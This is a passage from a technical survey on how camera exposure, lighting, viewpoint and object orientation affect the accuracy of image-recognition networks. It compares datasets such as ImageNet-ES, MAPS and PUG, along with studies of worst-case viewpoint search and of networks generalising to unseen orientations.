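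Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, but by up to 18.2 points at some manual settings. The lamps have limited influence on how a screen looks because it gives off its own light. The camera settings mattered far more. ResNet-50 correctly named 86% of the original photographs, 32% of those taken with automatic exposure and 80% of those taken at its best manual setting.

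The successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, replaces the screen with prints, which only reflect the light in the room. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, printed the 1,000 test photographs on glare-resistant A4 plastic sheets and photographed them from 28 cm away under six settings of the two lamps. The settings varied how strong the light was and which side it came from. The researchers left out complete darkness because the prints came out black. The process produced 192,000 pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of their 12 models and the average for all 12.

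| Model | Originals | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, average of 27 manual settings | Print, automatic exposure | Print, average of 27 manual settings | Print, most confident of 27 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86 | 32 | 50 | 18 | 12 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 with extra data and digital alterations | 87 | 53 | 61 | 36 | 24 | 65 |
| SwinV2-B | 92 | 60 | 66 | 31 | 19 | 55 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 95 | 79 | 78 | 46 | 29 | 74 |
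| DINOv2-g | 95 | 84 | 80 | 63 | 35 | 83 |
| Average of all 12 | 91 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 21 | 60 |

The large pretrained models, OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g, did much better than ResNet-50, but even DINOv2-g lost 32 points on prints photographed with automatic exposure. The average over manual settings is a harsh measure, since a fast shutter in a dim room can leave almost nothing to recognise. The last column shows results for Lens, a method that takes all 27 shots and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. It scored about 26 points higher on average than automatic exposure, so a large part of the drop came from how the camera exposed the print. Some of the pictures Lens chose looked too dark or too bright to people.

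In *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the choice of lamp setting explained little of a mid-sized CLIP model's drop in accuracy when the camera set exposure automatically. The model scored 34.9% on the prints under the worst of the six lamp settings and 39.4% under the best, compared with 87.6% on the original photographs. Printing, exposure and the dimness of the room could each explain some of the remaining drop, but the published results do not separate them.

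One would expect lamp position to have only a small effect on flat prints. When a lamp moves from left to right, the two sides of a real box swap brightness. In a printed photograph of a box, both sides lie in the same plane, so they brighten or darken almost together, and the printed shadows and highlights stay where they are. The 2024 paper acknowledges this limitation for its screen and suggests using real objects or prints, but prints solve only part of the problem because they are also flat. The datasets also lack the motion blur that a slow shutter usually causes, because nothing in the scene moves.

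Both studies used older encoders and did not include DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, which had closed most of the gap on ObjectNet, so it is unknown how much these newer models reduce the drop on prints.

### What digital changes leave out

Many robustness tests alter existing photographs on a computer, which is much cheaper than taking new ones. Changes of brightness and contrast apply the same rising curve to every pixel, so they can't make the darker of two pixels the brighter one. They therefore can't turn a photograph of a box lit from the left into one of the same box lit from the right. Such a test can show that a network still recognises objects in a dimmer picture, but not whether it recognises them when the lamp has moved.

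Digital changes also can't restore what the camera failed to record. Suppose a camera stores whole numbers from 0 to 255 in proportion to the light, and the two sides of the box should have the values 48 and 13. If the exposure is 20 times too long, both sides reach 255 and the edge between them disappears. If the exposure is 40 times too short, the values are 1.2 and 0.3, which the camera stores as 1 and 0. Multiplying by 40 afterwards gives 40 and 0 instead of 48 and 13, and also multiplies the noise by 40.

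Im and colleagues tested whether digital changes could make up for poor exposure. They added changes in hue, saturation and brightness to the alterations used by seven methods that help CLIP by combining its answers on several altered copies of a picture. On the screen photographs, all seven became less accurate, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On the prints, each changed by less than a point. Taking new photographs worked far better. Choosing the one of 27 real shots that gave the most confident prediction raised plain CLIP's accuracy on the prints from 37.7% to 61.1%.

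The results for training are similar. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further with digital alterations and tested it on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs digitally degraded by blur, noise and other effects. Adding two aggressive sets of alterations, AugMix and DeepAugment, to simple ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Using real photographs of the screen for half of the training pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

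Part of that last gain may be specific to the set-up, because the training and test pictures came from the same room, screen and camera. Digital alterations don't always fail, either. The second ResNet-50 in the table, whose training included AugMix and DeepAugment, did far better than the first on both screens and prints. But it was also trained on more photographs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the alterations or the extra photographs helped.

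### Relighting solid objects

Testing a new lamp position properly requires either a solid object or a program that can redraw the light on one. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used IC-Light, a generative model that redraws a photograph under new lighting. They described the light as a set of soft spots, each with a position, a strength and a radius, and used a search program to adjust these to minimise the score CLIP gave the correct label. Penalties kept the picture similar to the original and the spots apart. Several versions of CLIP performed substantially worse on the resulting pictures, as did VLMs that answer in text, including LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2.

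Because the search looks for harmful lighting, the results show that such lighting exists, but not how often it would occur in real photographs. IC-Light may also change details of the object as it redraws the picture. The similarity penalty limits these changes but can't rule them out.

Rendering avoids that problem because the object's shape and material stay fixed. In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) relit rendered objects to test VGGT, a large model built on DINOv2. VGGT estimates a scene's 3D shape and the camera positions from several pictures. The researchers replaced the usual three lamps with darker, brighter, overhead or coloured light in one or both pictures of a pair. They measured how far matching points in the two pictures were from the positions implied by VGGT's camera estimates,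 and counted an error above 10 pixels as a failure.

When VGGT succeeded, its typical error hardly changed under any of the lights, but it failed more often when only one picture had overhead light or strong neon or rainbow colours. It did well when both pictures had the same change, so its difficulty was apparently more in matching pictures with different lighting than in the unusual light itself. An older approach, which finds matching points with the network SuperGlue and then calculates the geometry, was more sensitive to the changes and failed more often. Bratulić and colleagues suggest that VGGT benefits from the strong colour changes in its training.

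VGGT also used shadows. In scenes with several identical, symmetrical objects arranged in a circle, such as bottles, it could work out the camera positions when light from one side cast shadows that distinguished one side of the scene from the other. It and every other method in the comparison failed under symmetrical light, which cast no such shadows. A model that ignored lighting completely would therefore have missed the only clue to the camera positions.

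## Comparing the three changes, on average and in the worst case

Turning a chair by 30° might lower a network's accuracy by 10 points, while halving the light on the chair might lower it by 2. If the turn were 5° and the lamp were dimmed to a hundredth of its strength, the dimming might do more harm. As with the recordings from neurons, nobody can say which change harms recognition most until changes in viewpoint, size and lighting are measured on a common scale.

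### Three possible scales

One option is to match the changes by how much they alter the pixels, as Ratan Murty and Arun did when they compared the effects of rotation, size and position in monkeys. This works less well for lighting. A slightly stronger lamp changes every pixel on a chair but leaves it just as easy to recognise. Shrinking a distant chair from 20 pixels to 10 changes few pixels but may make it unrecognisable.

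Another way to compare the three changes is to test each over its whole physical range, for example every viewing direction, every distance from 1 m to 100 m, and every light level from dusk to noon. Researchers still have to choose the limits, and their choice can determine the result.

The third scale accounts for how often each change occurs. Suppose 1% of the boxes in a warehouse have tipped over and 30% stand in dim light. If tipping lowers a network's accuracy on affected boxes by 40 points and dim light lowers it by 5, tipping reduces overall accuracy by 0.4 points and dim light by 1.5. Dim light is the bigger problem in this warehouse, although tipping is far more harmful when it occurs. This scale is the most useful to anyone deploying a network, but none of the datasets below includes an estimate of how often its conditions occur in the world.

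### How MAPS compares nine factors

MAPS, the 2026 dataset of 2,618 object models in 560 categories, uses physical ranges. Galella and colleagues scaled every object to the same size and placed each one alone against a plain colour, under a single lamp. The camera can go all the way round the object, move through 180° of elevation, and roll through a full circle. Its distance from the object varies from 1 to 8 units, and each object is at most about one unit across. The lamp can shine from any direction, and its power varies tenfold. The other two factors are the hue and saturation of the background.

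For the main test, the researchers chose 100 categories that span the collection and rendered each object 5,000 times. They set the nine factors by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal slices and takes one value from each slice. A grid with ten values per factor would have needed a billion pictures per object. They then ran the pictures through 20 networks, ranging from AlexNet, which classifies 57% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, to ConvNeXt-Base, which classifies 84% correctly.

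They measured more than right and wrong answers. A network gives every category a score and picks the highest. The *decision margin* is the score of the correct category minus the highest score among the others:

$y_c(\theta) = z_c(\theta) - \max_{i \neq c} z_i(\theta)$

Here $\theta$ stands for the nine scene factors, $c$ for the correct category and $z_i$ for the score of category $i$. If the correct category, "strawberry", scores 9 and the highest-scoring wrong category, "fig", scores 6, the margin is 3. If the camera moves back and the scores become 5 and 6, the margin is −1 and the network is wrong. A shrinking margin shows that a network is getting closer to an error before it makes one.

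For each network and object, Galella and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the nine factors. They first rescaled the margin and the factors to have a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of −0.5 for distance means the margin falls by half a standard deviation when distance rises by one standard deviation. A second regression added squares and products of the factors, since a straight line can't describe a network that does best at eye level and worse from both above and below.

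Distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear regression, and margins shrank as the camera moved away. Camera roll, camera elevation and background saturation also had considerable effects, while the three lighting factors had smaller ones. In the second regression, elevation had a strong squared term, so margins fell increasingly fast towards the highest and lowest views. Distance and elevation were among the top three factors for all 20 networks.

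The networks differed more in their sensitivity to the other factors. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, for example, are equally accurate on ImageNet but differ markedly in how sensitive they are to background saturation and lamp power. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, had sensitivities more like those of transformers than those of older convolutional networks.

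### Would other ranges give another ranking?

The coefficients depend on the ranges the researchers sampled. Suppose a network's margin falls by 0.5 for each unit of distance and rises by 2 for each unit of lamp power. Over the ranges in MAPS (1 to 8 for distance, 0.1 to 1 for power), distance's coefficient would be about twice as large as power's. If the camera only moved between 1 and 2.75 units, power's coefficient would be about twice as large as distance's for the same network.

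The range for distance is wide. An object 224 pixels across at 1 unit is about 28 pixels across at 8 units, and in half of the pictures the camera is more than 4.5 units away. Distance also removes detail, which turning an object or moving a lamp doesn't do in the same way, so some of its effect may come from lost information that no network could make up for. Training a second network on small objects, as in the digit tests, would show how much of the effect comes from this loss.

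A correlation coefficient also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. If the margin falls from 12 to 6 as the camera moves away, it correlates strongly with distance, but the model makes no mistakes. A fall from 1 to −1 does produce a mistake, because the margin drops below zero.

All 20 networks learned from ImageNet alone. This makes the comparison between designs fair, but it does not show the effect of training data, which mattered much more than design in Abbas and Deny's tests of unusual poses. Galella and colleagues suggest that the networks fail at distances and elevations that ImageNet's photographers seldom used. If they are right, the ranking reflects ImageNet as much as the networks, and models trained on billions of varied pictures could produce a different ranking.

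### Two earlier datasets disagree about lighting

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, tested networks trained on a wider range of data. The 11 networks included CLIP and several trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. They adapted each network to rendered objects from 54 categories, shown in one standard setting, and then changed one factor at a time on objects the network had not trained on.

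*PUG* (2023), by Bordes and colleagues, used a video-game engine to render 724 objects from 151 ImageNet categories, also changing one factor at a time. It tested 11 networks without further training on the rendered objects. The table gives averages over the networks in each study. The first column of figures shows drops in accuracy, so higher numbers are worse, while the second shows accuracy itself.

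| What changed | Drop, Ibrahim and colleagues | Accuracy, *PUG* |
|---|---|---|
| Object's pose | 50 points | 44% (turned left or right), 26% (tipped forwards or backwards), 24% (tipped sideways) |
| Background | 22 points | 29% |
| Size | 20 points | 41% |
| Position | 6 points | not tested |
| Lighting | 3 points | 8% |

The drops in the first column are for fully retrained networks. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, the three changes ranked in the same order, with drops of 42 points for pose and 2 for lighting. CLIP dropped 51 points for pose after full retraining and 42 after last-layer retraining. Its drops were similar without any retraining, even for a version trained on 2 billion images. Sensitivity to pose is therefore not limited to networks trained on ImageNet, at least among the models of 2022.

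Lighting is the least harmful change in Ibrahim and colleagues' study and by far the most harmful in *PUG*. Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the colour of the light. They suggest that networks coped because shifting the colours of training photographs imitates this change well, whereas no simple pixel operation imitates a new pose. *PUG* used white light and six fully saturated colours, such as pure red. Normalisation can remove an ordinary tint, but pure red light may leave the green and blue channels empty, with no information to restore.

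*PUG* also placed the objects on a plain salt flat when it changed their pose or size, but in an opera house when it changed the light. Part of the low accuracy may come from the opera house, and the published averages don't separate its effect from that of the lighting.

The effect of size also depends on the range tested. *PUG* varied size by a factor of about three, and networks did nearly as well as when the object only turned left or right. MAPS varied distance by a factor of eight, and distance was the most harmful factor. Unusual viewpoints harm recognition considerably in all three datasets, but the results don't support any general ranking of size and lighting.

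### Average and worst-case robustness

All of these figures are averages over many conditions. *Average robustness* is the share of correct answers when the viewing condition is random. *Worst-case robustness* is the share of objects that a network recognises under every condition in a given range. If $a(o,v)$ is 1 when the network names object $o$ correctly under condition $v$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

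$A_{average} = \text{mean}_{o}\,\text{mean}_{v}\; a(o,v), \qquad A_{worst} = \text{mean}_{o}\,\min_{v}\; a(o,v)$

A network that recognises each object from 99% of directions has an average robustness of 99%. Its worst-case robustness is zero, because it fails on every object from at least one direction. Changing how often each condition occurs in the test can change the average but not the worst case, which depends only on the limits of the range of conditions tested.

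Random testing easily misses rare failures. If a network fails on one view in 1,000, a test of 50 random views finds no failure 95% of the time, and a test of 1,000 finds none 37% of the time. Fixed collections of photographs have the same problem. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that ObjectNet and similar datasets include many uncommon viewpoints but can't measure performance at the worst one. Measuring that requires a worst-case search, in which a program uses the network's results so far to choose the next condition to test.

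### Searching for bad viewpoints

ViewFool, a method from 2022, searches for viewpoints from which a network fails. It starts with photographs of an object from many sides and uses them to fit a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that stores the object's shape and colours and can draw it from new positions. The search then repeats a short loop:

1. The program draws a batch of camera positions from a probability distribution and renders the object from each.
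2. The network under test labels the pictures, and the program records its loss, a number that rises as the network gives less weight to the correct label.
3. The program shifts the distribution towards the positions with the highest losses.

Left to itself, the distribution would shrink to a single point. ViewFool therefore maximises

$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}[\text{loss}(v)] + \lambda H(p)$

where $p$ is the distribution of viewpoints, $H(p)$ is its entropy, which is high when the distribution is spread out, and $\lambda$ sets how much the spread counts. A region of bad views is more useful than a single one because nobody can put a real camera in exactly the right place. It is also less likely to result from a small flaw in the rendering. Networks failed on these views much more often than on random views within the same limits, and the method also worked on a handful of real objects.

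*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* criticises ViewFool for finding too narrow a range of viewpoints. ViewFool's single distribution tends to settle on one region of viewpoints that cause errors, though an object may have several. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, instead use a mixture of distributions and train networks on the resulting views.

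### Errors inside the training range

ViewFool tested networks trained on photographs, so the bad views may have been rare or absent in training. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled out this explanation by controlling the training images. They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, all in the same material and against the same background. For each image, they drew the camera and light settings at random from fixed ranges, with every value equally likely. The object could be upright, sideways or upside down, under one to four lamps of any colour.

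After training networks on these pictures, the researchers took new pictures that a network had named correctly and searched for errors at nearby camera or light settings. They made small random changes to the settings, rendered the results and kept those that most reduced the network's confidence in the correct label. They then made further changes around these, for up to 15 rounds, without leaving the training range. The last four columns show how often the search found an error and how far the settings had moved on average, as a share of their range.

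| Network | Accuracy on random pictures | Errors found by moving the camera | Average camera change | Errors found by changing the light | Average light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% | 25% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| DeiT (distilled) | 64% | 86% | 1.2% | 55% | 4.5% |
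| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

The first two are convolutional networks designed to tolerate sideways shifts of the picture, and the last two are vision transformers. The camera could be up to 8 units away on any side, a range of 16 units, so a change of 1.8% is about 0.3 units. For a camera 4 units from the object, that is a turn of roughly 4°.

These percentages make camera and light changes roughly comparable by expressing both as shares of the range on which the network trained. On this scale, the networks were more sensitive to the camera, since the search found errors more often and closer to the starting point. The size of the change needed to cause an error can also measure robustness. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) reports an early search for harmful lighting in which small changes were enough to cause errors at first. As the network trained on the harmful pictures, the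 search needed dramatic changes and sometimes failed to find any error.

Madan and colleagues found errors on pictures from the same ranges as the training pictures, so these are not OOD failures in the usual sense. The network had trained on those categories, from all directions and under all kinds of light, and still failed when the camera moved slightly. Training on every combination of object and range of viewing conditions may thus raise average accuracy without making a network reliable throughout each range.

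There are two reasons for caution. First, these networks were far from accurate even without a search. A network that is wrong on a quarter of random pictures has many errors to find, and the less accurate networks in the table generally failed more often. Second, half a million training pictures cover these ranges thinly. With one lamp, 21 numbers describe the camera and light. Cutting each number's range in half gives about 2 million combinations, four times the number of training pictures, so a condition can lie inside the training range and still be quite far from any training picture.

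A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that high average accuracy doesn't prevent such errors. Madan and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of numbers into two groups drawn from separate ranges. The networks were right more than 99% of the time, yet the search found an error near almost every correctly sorted list unless the training set was extremely large. Lists of 100 numbers required almost a hundred times as much training data as lists of 20, and for lists of 500, even 10 million examples were not enough. Pictures are very different from such lists, so the experiment shows what can happen, but its figures don't apply to image recognition.

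The study also offers some support for Galella and colleagues' explanation of their results. When Madan and colleagues plotted errors on random pictures against the camera settings, they saw no clear pattern, even for upside-down views. Networks trained evenly on all views apparently had no particular trouble with unusual ones, as one would expect if photographers' habits cause much of the trouble in networks trained on ImageNet.

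### People must still recognise the object

An error in a worst-case search counts against a network only if the picture still shows what the object is. Without limits, the search could make any network fail by removing all the light. ViewFool therefore restricts how far the camera can turn and move. Madan and colleagues kept the object in the frame and well lit, and small changes to a recognisable picture usually leave it recognisable. But they report no test with human observers, and people may also have struggled with some of their starting pictures, which show objects from arbitrary angles and without their usual colours.

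MAPS has a similar gap. Its checks show that every object has at least one good view, but not that a person could name the same object from below, at 8 units, in a tenth of the light. Galella and colleagues inspected the objects by eye and reversed the search to look for settings in which a network gets the answer right. For all but five of the 2,618 objects, at least one of three networks was right somewhere in the nine-factor range. The other five, mostly long objects such as trains, became recognisable once the camera moved closer than 1 unit.

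## When networks carry recognition over to unseen orientations

A network trained on a Ford Thunderbird only from the front may still recognise it from the side, if what it learned from side views of other cars also applies to the Thunderbird. To find out when this happens, several groups have chosen every training image themselves, left out certain views of certain objects, and tested their networks on the views they had left out.

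### More combinations from the same number of images

Madan and colleagues worked with two grids of objects and views. The first used iLab photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six kinds of vehicle seen from six directions, or 36 combinations. The second, Biased-Cars, consists of rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of angle, or 25 combinations. Its scenes vary in lighting, background, paint and distance, and other objects partly hide some of the cars.

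Madan and colleagues first set aside one cell from every row and column as a fixed test set, six in iLab and five in Biased-Cars. They drew the training images from some or all of the remaining cells, so data diversity could rise to 83% for iLab and 80% for Biased-Cars. The total stayed at 70,000 training images for iLab and 3,400 for Biased-Cars, however many cells they used. They had chosen these totals by adding images until accuracy on the held-out cells stopped rising, so more images of the same combinations would have helped little.

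As diversity rose, the networks became much better on the held-out cells and somewhat worse on new images from the training cells. This decline is unsurprising, since each training cell supplied fewer images and each category looked more varied. Both trends appeared in five convolutional designs. They apply to a combined score for naming the object and the view, and accuracy on one task alone did not always rise.

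Madan and colleagues tested whether filling more cells improves accuracy just because the nearest training view of an object gets closer to the held-out one. They started with the cells closest in angle to the held-out ones, then added cells further and further away. Accuracy on the held-out cells still rose, even though each addition made the training set less similar to the test set.

The remaining gap can be large. Sakai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on four such grids, including iLab and their ten rendered cars. At the lowest diversity, accuracy was at least 20 points lower in the empty cells than in the filled cells on every dataset, and about 70 points or more lower on the worst. At medium diversity, it was 10 to 50 points lower. Even when training covered nine of the ten orientations of each car, accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the missing one.

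Madan and colleagues also compared two ways of learning the two tasks. In a *shared* network, both tasks use the same convolutional layers, and only the last layers differ. The *separate* design uses one network for the object and another for the view. On new images from the training cells, the shared networks were as good as the separate ones or slightly better. On the held-out cells, the separate networks were far better, and accuracy fell step by step as the two tasks shared more layers.

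A separate design with an eighth as many units still beat a very wide shared one, so the advantage did not come from having more units. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to preserve information about the view to report it, whereas a network that only names the car can discard it. Comparing the two designs only on in-distribution images would have favoured the shared one, which does worse on new combinations.

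### Scores for single units

To find out what changes inside the networks, Madan and colleagues scored each unit in the last convolutional layer. Let $a_{ij}$ be the unit's average response to category $i$ from view $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its preferred category $i^*$ is the one with the highest average over all views. If $\hat a$ is that average and $\bar a$ is the average response to all the other categories, the selectivity score is

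$S = \dfrac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}$

The invariance score depends only on the preferred category:

$I = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right)$

The specialisation score is the geometric mean of the two:

$\Gamma = \sqrt{S \cdot I}$

Suppose a unit responds to its preferred category with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 from three views, and to the other categories with 0.1 on average. The mean for the preferred category is 0.7, so selectivity is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The responses span 0.5, so invariance is 0.5, and specialisation is √0.375, or about 0.61. (The actual procedure first stretches each unit's averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, a step left out here to keep the numbers simple.)

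Swapping categories and views in the formulas scores units on how much they prefer a particular view whatever the object. In the shared networks, about half of the units were more selective for category and half for view. In the separate networks, every unit specialised in its branch's task. The median specialisation score and accuracy on the held-out cells both rose with data diversity, and both were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Most of the difference in specialisation came from invariance, while selectivity changed less.

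The invariance score measures how stable a unit's response is, while the neuroscientists' tuning correlation measures how stable its preferences are. A unit can do well on one and badly on the other. The first unit in the table is the one just described, and both it and the second are invented.

| Unit | Preferred category, views 1 to 3 | Second category | Third category | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialisation | Tuning correlation, views 1 and 3 |
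|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

The second unit scores as more specialised under the formula, but from the third view it responds most to the wrong category. The first unit always responds most to the right category, even though its response falls by more than half.

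Zhivago and Arun found that selective neurons in monkey IT cortex look less tolerant than others when tolerance means a constant firing rate, and more tolerant when it means a constant preference. A high invariance score in a network and a high tuning correlation in IT therefore can't be treated as the same property. Madan and colleagues found that selectivity and invariance rise together from one training set to the next, but this doesn't conflict with the IT result because the recordings compare neurons within the same brain. A fair comparison would compute both measures for networks and brains, using the same objects and views.

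A network whose individual units have low invariance scores may still recognise objects at unseen orientations, because its last layer combines many units, as a linear decoder does. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that their single-unit scores may not capture every way that networks generalise.

### A map of the orientations that networks recover

Average accuracy over the held-out cells doesn't show which orientations a network recognises. Cooper, Boix and colleagues (2021) asked which ones it does recognise in *To Which Out-Of-Distribution Object Orientations Are DNNs Capable of Generalizing?* The revised version, retitled *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, first posted in 2021), describes the answer in detail.

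In each experiment, a network learned to tell apart 50 individual objects of one type (aeroplanes, cars or Shepard–Metzler cube figures), so guessing would be right 2% of the time. Between 10 and 40 of the objects were *fully seen*, meaning that the training images showed them in all orientations. The rest were *partly seen*, with training images that covered a full turn about one axis but only narrow ranges about the other two, in one case about 6° and 14° either way. Cooper and colleagues call these the *seed* orientations. Every object had 4,000 images, however many objects were fully seen.

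Three angles describe any orientation, so orientations can be plotted as points in a cube with one angle along each axis. Cooper and colleagues divided this cube into small blocks and computed the network's accuracy on partly seen objects in each. To map the results in two dimensions, they averaged over one of the angles. In one of these maps, accuracy was highest at the seed orientations in the middle. A band of fairly good accuracy stretched from there sideways and along the edges in a figure eight, enclosing two dark patches of lower accuracy.

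The band consisted mainly of in-plane rotations of the seed orientations. In another experiment, the seed views showed aeroplanes from the front, and the network also recognised them from behind, where the outline is the same. To check that these patterns were regular, Cooper and colleagues tried to predict each map from the geometry alone. A single turn about a single axis can take an object from any orientation to any other. For an orientation $\theta$, let $\phi_s$ be the angle of the turn that leads to it from seed orientation $s$, let $\mathbf{e}_s$ be the axis of that turn, and let $\mathbf{c}$ be the camera's line of sight. The first two parts of the predictor are

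$A(\theta) = \max_s \left(1 - \phi_s/\pi\right), \qquad E(\theta) = \max_s \left|\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{e}_s\right|$

$A$ is high when some seed orientation is only a small rotation away. If the nearest seed orientation is 45° away, $A$ is 0.75. $E$ is high when the rotation is close to in-plane, meaning that its axis lies close to the line of sight. It is 1 for a pure in-plane rotation by any angle and 0.5 if the axis is 60° off the line of sight. The third part computes the same two quantities from the orientations in which the object has the same silhouette as in the seed views. An S-shaped curve rescales each of the four numbers, and their sum is the prediction.

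The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was above 0.8 in every condition. Rules that only marked the seed orientations or assigned random values had very low correlations. Cooper and colleagues fitted the curves by maximising this same correlation, so the high values show that the rule describes these maps well but don't show that it would predict a new map equally well. The correlation also reflects only where the network does better or worse, so a high value doesn't mean the network is accurate overall.

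Small rotations were the best single predictor for the Shepard–Metzler figures, and in-plane rotations for aeroplanes and cars. Silhouettes mattered only in special cases.

### Transfer grows mainly for in-plane rotations

Accuracy on the unseen orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were Shepard–Metzler figures, or vice versa. As accuracy rose, the in-plane part of the predictor fitted the maps better and the small-rotation part fitted them worse, so the extra fully seen objects helped mostly with in-plane rotations of familiar views. Accuracy stayed at chance or below for the orientations that the predictor classified as out of reach.

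All four designs, including a vision transformer and a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain, showed this limit. Neither pretraining on ImageNet nor halving the number of images changed the pattern much. The same networks correctly classified objects at the difficult orientations if they had seen those objects at every orientation in training, so the images weren't ambiguous.

Cooper and colleagues propose that invariance spreads through shared features from objects seen in all orientations to those seen in only some. Suppose a unit comes to detect an engine under a wing. After training on 40 aeroplanes in all orientations, it responds to the engine however the picture is turned. It then responds in the same way to similar engines on a forty-first aeroplane, even in orientations in which the network never saw that aeroplane.

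As evidence, they compared each active unit's average response in the seed orientations with its response in the new ones, using the same formula as Zhivago and Arun's constancy of rate. Networks were more accurate on partly seen objects in the experiments where their units were more invariant for those objects. Averaged over a network, invariance for partly seen objects also closely tracked invariance for fully seen ones, with most values differing by about 0.1 or less. The score makes units look more invariant than they are, because it counts only units that respond strongly in both sets of orientations. It therefore excludes units that respond to the seed views but not to the new ones, which are the clearest failures of invariance.

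It is less clear why the invariance spreads no further. Cooper and colleagues speculate that the cause is self-occlusion, where one part of an object hides another as it turns. Experiments with bent wires, which have very little self-occlusion, suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

### What networks learn from views about one axis

Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell apart up to 10,000 "paperclips", each a wire with eight randomly placed corners. The training images showed each paperclip in one to twelve evenly spaced views, turned only about the vertical axis. The test images showed the paperclips turned about all three axes.

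They compared the results with three older theories of recognition. A system that builds a complete 3D model of each object should recognise it from everywhere after a few views. A system that looks up the nearest stored picture should succeed only close to a training view, whichever way the object turns. The third theory, in which the system combines stored views, follows from the formula for in-depth rotation, $x(\theta) = X\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta$. It has only two unknowns for each corner, $X$ and $Z$, so two views are enough to calculate every other view about the same axis. For example,

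$x(90°) = x(30°) - x(-30°)$

A system that did this would recognise the paperclip from any angle about the vertical axis, though not necessarily about the others.

The networks matched none of the three exactly. With one or two training views, they recognised a paperclip only near those views. With three or more, they recognised the views in between much better than looking up the nearest picture would allow. But when all the training views lay between −30° and 30°, the networks failed outside that range, however many views it contained, although the formula above would have let them recognise the paperclip through a full turn. Networks trained on 12 views spanning a full turn about the vertical axis also failed when the paperclip turned about a different axis. Results were similar for chairs without surface texture and for other network designs.

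The networks also recognised objects better at orientations between two training views than at orientations the same distance outside them. With training views at −15° and 15°, they did better at 0° than at 30°, though both are 15° from the nearest training view. Spreading training views over the whole axis therefore covers more orientations than adding views within a narrow range.

Increasing the number of paperclips in training from 10 to 10,000 also greatly improved recognition from behind, between 100° and 260°, even though the training views of every paperclip were all at −60°, 0° and 60°. What the network learns about one paperclip evidently helps it recognise others.

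The two studies seem to give opposite results for in-plane rotation. Cooper and colleagues found that recognition transferred best to in-plane rotations, while Siddiqui and colleagues found them particularly hard. The likely reason is that some objects in the first study had training images in all orientations, including in-plane rotations, while none of the paperclips in the second did. When Siddiqui and colleagues added randomly rotated pictures to the training set, recognition improved for in-plane rotation but not for tipping the paperclip forwards or backwards. So the networks had no built-in ability to undo in-plane rotation, but they could learn to do so from examples and, in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, apply this to other objects.

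Transfer to new kinds of object is also limited. In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, researchers trained networks on many views of objects but left out all cars, all planes or all chairs. The networks' shape judgements matched people's for new objects from familiar categories, but not for objects from the category left out.

### Can a network learn a symmetry from some of the classes?

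A symmetry here is a change that leaves the correct label the same, such as turning a picture of a chair. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask whether a network trained on some objects seen from every side, and others seen only from the front, will extend what it learned from the first group to the second.

One test used handwritten digits rotated to eight angles. The training set included every digit at every angle, except that one digit, such as the 5, never appeared upright. Three standard network designs were much less accurate on upright 5s than on other new images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the training set did not help, but using more than eight angles did.

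To explain this, Perin and Deny use the mathematical result that extremely wide networks, with standard training, give the same answers as *kernel regression*. This method predicts a new picture's label from its similarity to each training picture. The network's architecture determines how this similarity is measured, and training doesn't change it.

They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each shown at $N$ angles, with one picture missing from the training set. If the pictures are arranged in a ring, alternating between the classes, and the similarity between two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are, the error on the missing picture is

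$\varepsilon = \dfrac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}$

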